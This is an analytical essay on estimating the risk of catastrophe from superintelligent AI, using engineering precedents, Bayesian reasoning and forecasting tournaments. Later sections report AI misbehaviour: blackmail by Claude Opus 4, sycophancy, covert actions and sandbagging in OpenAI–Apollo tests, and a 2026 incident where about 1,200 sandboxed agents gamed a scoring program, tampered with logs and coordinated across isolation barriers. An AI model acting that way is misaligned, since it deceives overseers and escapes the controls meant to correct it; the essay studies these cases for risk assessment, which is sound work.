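Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. The case relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence, as it was for the bomb and the atmosphere, because nobody would be left to report the Earth's destruction. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion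 per year.

This episode shows that experts can miss a serious flaw in an important safety argument. But the corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so the flaw had not concealed a danger. Ord and colleagues give too little weight to this kind of outcome in discussing the LHC. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they think it would be overly bold to assume that without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that the machine would still be safe despite most mistakes in a proof of its safety, so it is reasonable to assume a risk far below 0.15%, though neither side can calculate it.

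It is easier to reduce the chance that the conclusion rests on a flawed argument. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this for black holes in 2008 by giving three arguments, each of which still works if the ones before it fail. First, tiny black holes should evaporate at once. Second, any that didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped ones made by cosmic rays and survived unharmed. Third, even if they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to destroy the Earth than it has left, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

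### Confident claims of doom and of safety

The correction raises a very low estimate because almost any fallback figure is higher, and it lowers a very high one because almost any fallback figure is lower. Suppose that an argument gives a 95% chance of failure if someone builds a superintelligence. A reader thinks that the argument has a 60% chance of being sound and that the risk is 10% if it isn't. The reader's estimate should be

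0.95 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61

or 61%. The next table keeps the 60% chance of soundness and varies the other two numbers.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Total with a fallback of 1% | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57.4% | 61% | 77% |
| 20% | 12.4% | 16% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.46% | 4.1% | 20.1% |

The total always lies between the argument's figure and the fallback. An argument for a 95% risk and another for a 0.1% risk differ by a factor of 950. If readers give each argument a 60% chance of being sound and use the same fallback of 10%, the two totals differ by a factor of only 15.

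Anyone who holds an extreme view must therefore be very sure of the reasoning or have an extreme fallback too. With a fallback of 10%, Yudkowsky could reach 99.5% only if the chance of a flaw in his argument were below about 1 in 180, even if the argument made doom certain. LeCun could stay below 0.01% only if the chance of a flaw in his argument were below 1 in 1,000. Both could reject the 10%. Yudkowsky might say that people would probably die even if he were wrong about how, and LeCun might say that nobody needs an argument to dismiss a danger for which there is no evidence. But then they disagree about the fallback, and better arguments about optimization or power-seeking won't settle that.

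The formula applies to the estimate an argument implies on its own. Hinton's 10–20% was his all-things-considered view, so it already allowed for the chance that he was wrong. Applying the formula to it would correct for that chance twice.

### Two tests from engineering

Engineers have also had to estimate the risk of rare disasters before they had much of a record, and some of their estimates can now be compared with what happened. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

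NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. The chance of losing at least two is about 39% at the engineers' rate, but only about one in a million at the managers'. Some of the engineers' figures came after *Challenger* and may have been influenced by it, so the 110 flights after that accident are a fairer test. At the engineers' rate, the expected number of losses in those flights was 1.1, and there was one, *Columbia* in 2003.

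Even slight doubt about the managers' reasoning would have helped. Someone who was 99% sure that they were right, with a fallback of 1 in 100, should have estimated

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,100, eleven times the managers' figure. That fallback was available because other rockets had a record. One safety officer started from 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches, about 1 in 25, and thought that special care might bring this down to 1 in 100.

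The other test is a far more careful analysis, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team, which spent three years on it. American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which set only a rough upper limit on the risk. Rasmussen's team used fault trees and similar diagrams to combine the failure rates of valves, pumps and people. They estimated about 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction.

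The NRC then asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated how often one cause disables several parts at once, but it also hadn't accounted for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

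In one calculation, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects every rod, it is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these figures as bounds, multiplied them and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times as high. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". A similar choice of averaging method separated Bates's headline risk of 1.6% from an average of nearly 10%. Considering the uncertainty in a single rod's failure rate would not have revealed the effect of this choice.

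The reviewers accepted experienced engineers' judgement-based estimates for individual steps, and noted that people who know horses well produce accurate betting odds. They were more worried about steps that nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. Carlsmith's last three premises are also about events that nobody has experienced.

In January 1979 the NRC (1979) announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, although it wanted its staff to use the method more. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the accident restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator mistakes, both of which contributed to the accident.

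The later record doesn't settle whether the total was right. American plants of this type have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. Rasmussen's central estimate implies 0.2 melts in 4,000 reactor-years, and an 18% chance of at least one. The top of his range implies one melt. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply to the reviewers, his average was too high by a factor of 12 and his error range too narrow by a factor of 13. So his critics and defenders agreed that he had overstated his precision, but disagreed about whether the plants were more dangerous than he thought. His team's ranking of the ways a reactor could fail proved more useful than its total.

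### Why testing can't show that failure is very unlikely

Testing the finished system instead of arguing about it might avoid these problems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how far this works for software whose failure could kill people. Aircraft makers often had to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

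Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and that its failure rate, λ, is constant. Starting, as Laplace did, with every value equally likely gives each λ a weight of e^(−λt₀), its chance of producing no failures. The probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is then

∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours, testers would need to run it for a billion hours first, which is about 114,000 years.

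A good record also can't give testers much confidence. If a company's last ten programs all met the standard, Laplace's rule gives the next one an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of meeting it too. Someone who ends up nearly certain that a new program is safe must have been nearly certain before the tests, and needs a reason for that other than the company's record.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought it still held. Faster computers can simulate far more hours of operation, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks its results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit, because the amount of feasible testing differs between systems. A failure rate of 1 in 100 is easy enough to establish. Their result therefore counts against inferring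 a one-in-a-million risk from a few years of trouble-free AI, but not against a rough estimate such as 10%.

### The risk if the argument is wrong

The fallback figure is the weakest part of the procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the lack of a validated model is true here almost by definition, since the fallback is the risk if the model has failed. Littlewood and Strigini met the same difficulty with mathematical proofs that a program is correct. In principle, one could estimate how often such proofs contain mistakes, but knowing that a particular proof was wrong would not help us judge whether the program fails constantly or hardly ever.

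A moderate fallback chosen out of modesty can be far too high, because most things that we know nothing about don't happen. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower.

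This is a good warning against treating 10% as the safe choice, but it doesn't justify a tiny fallback probability for AI. Geologists can correct the friend because Yellowstone has a record of eruptions, and there is no such record for superintelligent AI. A person who doubts one argument for AI risk also still knows other relevant things, for example that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human and that nobody has shown how to control one.

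That knowledge becomes easier to use if one asks how the argument might be wrong. Take the reader who gives a 40% chance to a flaw in the argument for 95%. Perhaps 25 of those 40 percentage points are for cases in which developers turn out to be able to give AI the goals they intend, and the risk is then 2%. The other 15 are for cases in which the argument misdescribes the danger but another exists, and the risk is 25%. The fallback is

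(0.25 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.25) / 0.40 ≈ 0.11

or 11%. These inputs are still guesses, so this doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, but other people can now see which guess they disagree with.

A second argument for the same conclusion also makes the fallback matter less, as it did for black holes. If three independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Changing the fallback from 0 to 100% would then move the total by only 6.4 percentage points. But arguments about superintelligence are seldom independent. The theorems about power, the counting argument and many takeover scenarios all assume that the system will pursue goals over long periods, and if that assumption is wrong, they all fail.

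Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could also be mistaken. They calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the original estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million. This reply works because their corrected figure is a thousand times the original. For an estimate of 20% and a fallback of 10%, the correction is small, so doubts about the formula hardly matter.

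### Possibilities nobody has listed

An argument can be sound in what it covers and still omit something. Lewis and his colleagues thought it was impossible in principle to list every way a reactor could fail. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its study, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once.

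The obvious remedy is to add a line for "something else" with its own probability. Suppose the listed possibilities imply a 20% risk of failure, and something unlisted has a 10% chance of happening instead. The total risk is then between 18% (0.9 × 20%), if the unlisted possibilities never lead to failure, and 28% (18% + 10%), if they always do. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine this kind of catch-all in their 2021 book *Beyond Uncertainty*. A person can know that her list is incomplete but have little basis for judging what the missing items are like or how probable they are together.

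They also reject the rule that discovering a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, an engineer who had never thought of a cable fire should add it to the list of possible accidents. The engineer also has reason to expect a pump and its backup to fail together more often than previously assumed, which changes the probabilities of accidents already on the list.

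Anthony DiGiovanni took the problem further in 2025. He argued that people who try to improve the long-term future are unaware of many possible effects of their actions and understand others only vaguely. A common reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. Ord and colleagues reply similarly to the objection that, by their reasoning, even dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They say that not dropping it seems just as likely to. DiGiovanni answers that having no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance is different from having reason to think they cancel out. He is right about that. The reply is still plausible for the pencil, where nobody can name a mechanism by which dropping it would do great good or harm, but much less so for superintelligence, where people can name mechanisms for both.

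Past surprises provide a better reply. Lewis and his colleagues asked whether anyone had, in the few years since Rasmussen's study, found a new kind of accident that would double or triple the estimated risk. Nobody had, and some of the group concluded that the study's omissions were probably modest. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could be so confident about such a complex machine. In 2011 a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. This was more a possibility that Rasmussen's team had listed and dismissed than one they had failed to imagine, since Lewis's group had specifically questioned the claim that earthquakes contributed almost nothing to the risk.

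## Whether evidence from existing systems can settle the number

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers constantly test today's AI systems, and millions of people use them. Bayes' rule determines how much the resulting evidence should change an estimate of the risk. Suppose someone has a 20% credence that building a superintelligence would end in failure, which is odds of 1 to 4. An observation that is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. One that is half as likely changes them to 1 to 8, or 11%. An observation that is equally likely either way leaves the estimate at 20%, even if it is dramatic.

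Settling the question would take much stronger evidence, with a combined likelihood ratio of 36 to reach 90% or about 1/25 to reach 1%. The observations would also have to be independent. A million polite conversations with one chatbot are closer to one observation than to a million, because whatever explains the first probably explains the rest.

### From weak systems to strong ones

A finding about today's systems matters for a superintelligence only if the two have something in common. Let T be the claim that current training methods give AI systems a lasting tendency to break rules when doing so helps them succeed. Suppose an incident had a 90% chance of happening if T is true and a 10% chance if T is false. The incident is then strong evidence for T, with a likelihood ratio of 9.

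It is much weaker evidence of failure. Developers might remove the tendency before anyone builds a superintelligence, or a superintelligence without it might be dangerous for some other reason. Perhaps T is true in 60% of the cases in which a superintelligence would end in failure and in 40% of the cases in which it wouldn't. If the incident bears on failure only through T, its probability is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if failure is coming

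0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 if it isn't

The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises the estimate from 20% to 26%. Even proof of T would raise it only to 27%. Someone who replaced the 60% and 40% with 90% and 30% would go from 20% to 38% on the same incident. The two people agree about what happened and what it shows about current training. Further incidents of the same kind wouldn't bring their estimates closer, because they disagree about how today's systems relate to a superintelligence.

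Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar distinction between proximate and ultimate estimates. Early in the COVID pandemic, hospitalisation rates were proximate and the share of infected people who would die was ultimate. For AI, the failure rates of current alignment techniques are proximate and extinction is ultimate. The essay objects to turning proximate findings into a figure such as "15% chance of extinction", because that requires a series of judgements about things that have never happened. The 60% and 40% above are such judgements. But anyone who thinks current failure rates do or don't matter for a superintelligence has also made a judgement of this kind, and writing it down at least lets other people dispute it.

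### The charge that doom makes no predictions

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case for doom in Yudkowsky and Soares's book avoids evidence altogether. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this to destroy the world. They think a theory about what training does to AI systems should predict something about the systems that companies already train, and that this one doesn't. They don't demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with both.

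The book's online appendix offers six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT began flattering its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect such behaviour if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits "human drives" better.

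*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point rebuttal signed S.K., answers that some behaviour is alien, such as one version of ChatGPT's obsession with spirals. It adds that human drives wouldn't be reassuring, since ordinary people have supported genocide. The second answer is better. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay agreed that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Whether a drive counts as alien or human therefore makes almost no difference to the probability of failure.

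S.K. also points out that no current system could survive on its own or take over, so even one that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Good behaviour today is then about equally likely whatever the system wants. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss any good behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes it without specific evidence.

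The cookie example supports the argument less than its proponents think. The cookies are little evidence of whether a colleague is generous or a patient poisoner. People eat them because they know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI, and the dispute is about how many such systems would be dangerous.

Yet Yudkowsky and Soares can't count bad behaviour in their favour and treat good behaviour as irrelevant. Suppose that serious misbehaviour by now had a 60% chance if failure is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at 20% should go up to 33% on seeing it and down to 12.5% on not seeing it. The chance of seeing it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 36%, and the average of the two possible results is

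0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%

which is the original estimate. This is true whatever the numbers, so nobody can expect, on average, to become more worried by looking. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that friendliness is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to be friendly. But it has to count for something if its absence would have counted against the companies.

Another commenter on the forum argued that much of the case for AI risk is logical, and that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only once systems are very capable. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in the laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish how probable the logical argument's premises are.

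A successful prediction also favours a theory over a rival only if the rival predicted something different. People who warned of doom years ago expected general-purpose AI agents when many of their critics did not, and they deserve credit for that. But their success doesn't count against an optimist who expected the same agents and thinks a superintelligence would be safe, a belief that is just as hard to test in advance as theirs. Predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards deserves even less credit because, as a third commenter pointed out, researchers had already seen this by 1998. They had rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards its goal without penalising it for heading away, and it learned to ride in circles.

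*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes a sensible middle position. It accepts the demand for testable predictions about earlier systems, but treats the wide variation in people's arguments for the risk as only weak evidence against it, since the field is young. It does count this disagreement as a reason to be wary of high probabilities of doom. An untested theory can deserve a credence of 10% or 20%, but it is hard to see how it could deserve Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

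### Two frameworks and one history

Blee-Goldman (2026), in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that evidence couldn't settle the probability of doom from AI even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, because that probability isn't "canonical". Blee-Goldman calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework arrives at roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, for example, because ordinary observations of orbits push all serious models towards one answer.

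The essay illustrates this with two frameworks based loosely on Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and Yudkowsky replied by comparing it to an incoming asteroid. Blee-Goldman treats each framework as a programming language in which some futures take less code to describe than others. One standard way to choose starting probabilities is to halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. Suppose the dangerous futures are 10 bits shorter than the safe ones in Yudkowsky's language and 10 bits longer in Bostrom's. They then start with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the safe futures in Yudkowsky's language, and 1/1,024 of it in Bostrom's. If the dangerous hypotheses imply a 90% risk and the safe ones 1%, a reasoner using Yudkowsky's language starts with a risk estimate of 89.9%,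 while one using Bostrom's starts with 1.1%.

Blee-Goldman gives two reasons why evidence won't bring people who hold the two frameworks closer to agreement, as it normally would. The first is that both frameworks fit the history of AI so far equally well. Neither predicted a catastrophe by now, so another year without one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Second, the same news can move the two reasoners' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. In Yudkowsky's framework, this shows that capabilities are advancing faster than control, so the risk goes up. In Bostrom's, it may be the warning that gets governments to act, so the risk goes down. If both reasoners started at 20%, and one thought the news twice as likely under failure as under success while the other thought it half as likely, they would end at 33% and 11%.

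A commenter objected that strong evidence is common, because arguments about doom are arguments about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and the world is full of information about all three. Blee-Goldman answered that plentiful evidence doesn't help unless it favours one side. If a theory of doom through deceptive AI and a theory of safety through strong institutions predict everything observed so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

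That answer leaves out the versions of each theory that predicted something else. Suppose that half of the dangerous hypotheses, by weight, predicted that AI agents would break out of a test by 2026, but only a tenth of the safe ones did. A person starts with 20% on the dangerous group and 80% on the safe group, and then some agents break out. The surviving hypotheses all predicted this, so a comparison among them gives a ratio of 1, as Blee-Goldman says. But the dangerous survivors began with 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and the safe ones with 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. The person should now put 10/18, or 56%, on the dangerous group, because the breakout eliminated half of that group and nine-tenths of the safe one, a difference that comparing only the survivors misses.

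Blee-Goldman could reply that the two frameworks would also disagree about the half and the tenth. They might, but this would have to be shown for each kind of evidence, and the mathematical appendix doesn't show it. The appendix treats the claim that evidence can't separate the two groups as a definition. Its main theorem proves that if AI risk meets this definition, people whose frameworks favour opposite futures will give very different estimates. The theorem is sound, but the essay assumes that AI risk meets the definition and that the two languages differ by many bits. The claim that disagreement will be permanent also depends on the assumption that most new evidence widens the gap between two people. If most of it narrows the gap, they will eventually agree, although this could take a very long time.

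The essay is wrong to claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change anyone's mind. A pessimist might expect a 10% chance per decade of an AI takeover that leaves survivors to notice it. That pessimist would give a thousand years without such a takeover a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

### Whether anyone could observe a permanent loss

Blee-Goldman's other argument concerns the event itself. Many definitions of existential risk refer to a permanent loss, meaning that humanity loses something and never recovers it. Any rule that judges whether a permanent loss occurs by examining a finite stretch of history, however long, will be wrong about some possible histories, because people might recover the year after the stretch ends or suffer the loss only then. This part of the argument is proved, and it applies to the "permanent loss of human control" in the definition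 of failure used here.

Blee-Goldman then claims that making the rule more accurate takes information that no computation can provide, so people have to supply it from their own frameworks. The proof assumes that recognising a permanent loss is as hard as any problem of its logical type. The essay does not show that it is this hard for the futures people worry about.

Estimating a probability doesn't require a perfect rule for predicting the outcome. Suppose a gambler with unlimited credit has a 60% chance of winning a dollar on each coin toss and otherwise loses a dollar. No finite number of tosses can prove that she will never again be back where she started. But once she is $20 ahead, the chance that she will ever return to that point is (0.4/0.6)²⁰, or about 0.03%. We can calculate this because we know how the coin behaves. Nobody knows the mechanism well enough to do the same for AI,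 and that would be just as much of a problem if the event had a deadline.

Forecasters can also define the event differently. Anyone alive in 2050 could check whether AI had left humans without effective control for the previous ten years. Extinction by a given date is just as definite, though no one would survive to confirm it. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys definitions that judge a catastrophe by what people could expect at the time, for example by how much it reduces the expected value of the future. Under such a definition, no one has to wait forever to learn whether the event happened, but the event whose probability forecasters are estimating is itself defined using probabilities.

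### Training bad behaviour away

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because all their practice will be on systems too weak to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They argue that developers will notice and correct problems during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Researchers can partly test this argument on today's systems.

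In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported one such correction. They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly doing badly on a test. In a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The optimists' theory predicts this kind of improvement, but so does the pessimists' theory, at least for systems that know when someone is testing them. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer.

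The result is still some evidence of safety, because training the behaviour away could easily have failed. If such a large fall in the behaviour had a 70% chance of happening if a superintelligence would be safe and a 50% chance if it wouldn't, it should lower a 20% estimate of the risk to about 15%.

The danger posed by the remaining 0.4% depends on what the system can do. When o3 deceives someone, people can usually repair the damage. But if a system could seize power whenever it chose to, a 0.4% chance of doing so at each of 1,000 independent opportunities would mean a 98% chance of it happening at least once. The fall from 13% is therefore most reassuring to someone who expects the rate to keep falling as systems grow more capable, and an experiment on one generation of models can't establish that it will.

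### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more dramatic evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers learned about the attack in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI released its own findings the same day and left some matters undisclosed.

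OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. According to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes, communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

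Pessimists can cite instrumental convergence as a rough prediction of the Hugging Face attack. The theory suggests that an agent that tries hard enough to get a high score may hide what it is doing and interfere with whoever awards the score, but it gives no date or probability for such an attack. Ajeya Cotra had worked on AI risk for years before she helped to investigate the attack, and she still titled her account in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She considers the attack a major warning and thinks it might be the last one.

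Her surprise doesn't by itself show that the risk is higher. An event raises the odds of failure only if it was more likely to happen if failure is coming than if it isn't. For example, an event with a 2% chance in the first case and a 1% chance in the second doubles the odds. Eight months earlier, the optimists Barnett and colleagues had named the exploitation of flawed rewards as one of the most plausible risks of future AI. They had also predicted that AI systems would become able to resist control in some circumstances while people could still correct them. Agents that cheated on a test, attacked a company and were then stopped fit that description quite well. But their essay gave no reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise the cheating among themselves, across barriers meant to keep them apart.

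A likelihood ratio between 1 and 3 therefore seems defensible, which would put an initial estimate of 20% between 20% and 43%. The number of agents shouldn't raise the ratio, because they were working on the same test and reading each other's messages, so their behaviour is much closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones.

This evidence becomes harder to use as systems become more capable. The agents left records that investigators could read. A stronger system with the same tendencies might hide what it did, or delay an attack because it realised that attacking now would get it shut down. Beyond some level of ability, safe and dangerous systems would both cause few visible incidents, and Blee-Goldman's claim that the evidence can't separate the two hypotheses would become much more plausible. Researchers can probably learn more from misbehaviour now, while AI systems are still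 bad at hiding it, than they can later.

Learning from the Hugging Face incident depends on finding its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the agents' behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

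Blee-Goldman recommends that rival camps agree on what a test result would mean before anyone runs the test. The essay's example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing power. A more immediate example is a test of whether remedies for the Hugging Face attack work. Suppose that OpenAI finds the cause and changes its training, and both camps agree in advance that similar behaviour has a 60% chance of returning in the next, more capable models if failure is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who put the chance of failure at 20% would raise it to 43% if the behaviour returned and lower it to 11% if it didn't, provided that the new models couldn't hide it. Someone who started at 3% would move to only about 8% or 1.5%. Either result would therefore be useful, but the two camps could still be far apart afterwards.

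## Asking forecasters and checking their record

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask many people for a figure, have them debate each other, and check whose forecasts have come true. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Philip Tetlock helped found, tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### The tournament

The Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. The organisers' call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week. It advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone. They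 then argued in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

One question in a forecasting tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report the answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and call the tournament the best exercise of its kind.

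| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability at 0.25% or below, and another quarter put it at 12% or above.

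These figures leave out a permanent loss of control that most people survive, so they are not estimates of failure as defined here. Several teams thought extinction unlikely mainly because it would be hard to kill nearly everyone. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down remote tribes. Even if they are right, the survivors might not be in control. The superforecasters put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

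### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people for being right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The tournament therefore used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), in which the organiser divides forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how well they predict another group's median forecast.

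Rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's forecast can produce honest work if they expect that group to be diligent and unbiased, because their best guess at the group's answer is then their own best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, this is true only when all three say 500 million. The argument also assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer.

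A study in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the panel, and a third entered a lottery that ignored their forecasts. On a scale where lower is better and the lottery group averages zero, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. So reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, though slightly worse when people had to forecast a range of values instead of a single one.

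All of those questions had answers within four weeks, and anyone could improve a forecast by looking up recent data. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the true probability of extinction from AI. They also point out that people in a future tournament could score well by slightly adjusting the published medians from this one. Later forecasts might then agree more closely without being more accurate.

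In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. For years after 2030, the reciprocal score depended on how accurate those predictions were. A superforecaster who privately believed in a 20% risk could say so without lowering her score, but she wouldn't be rewarded for being right. In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Better judges may be less worried, but superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

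### Why few minds changed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months. This is odd if the participants respected each other's judgement. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and meets an equally informed and careful person at 0.4% has a reason to lower their estimate a little, because a good judge has looked at the same arguments and reached a much lower number. The other person has the same reason to raise theirs. Most participants presumably thought the other side's judgement was worse.

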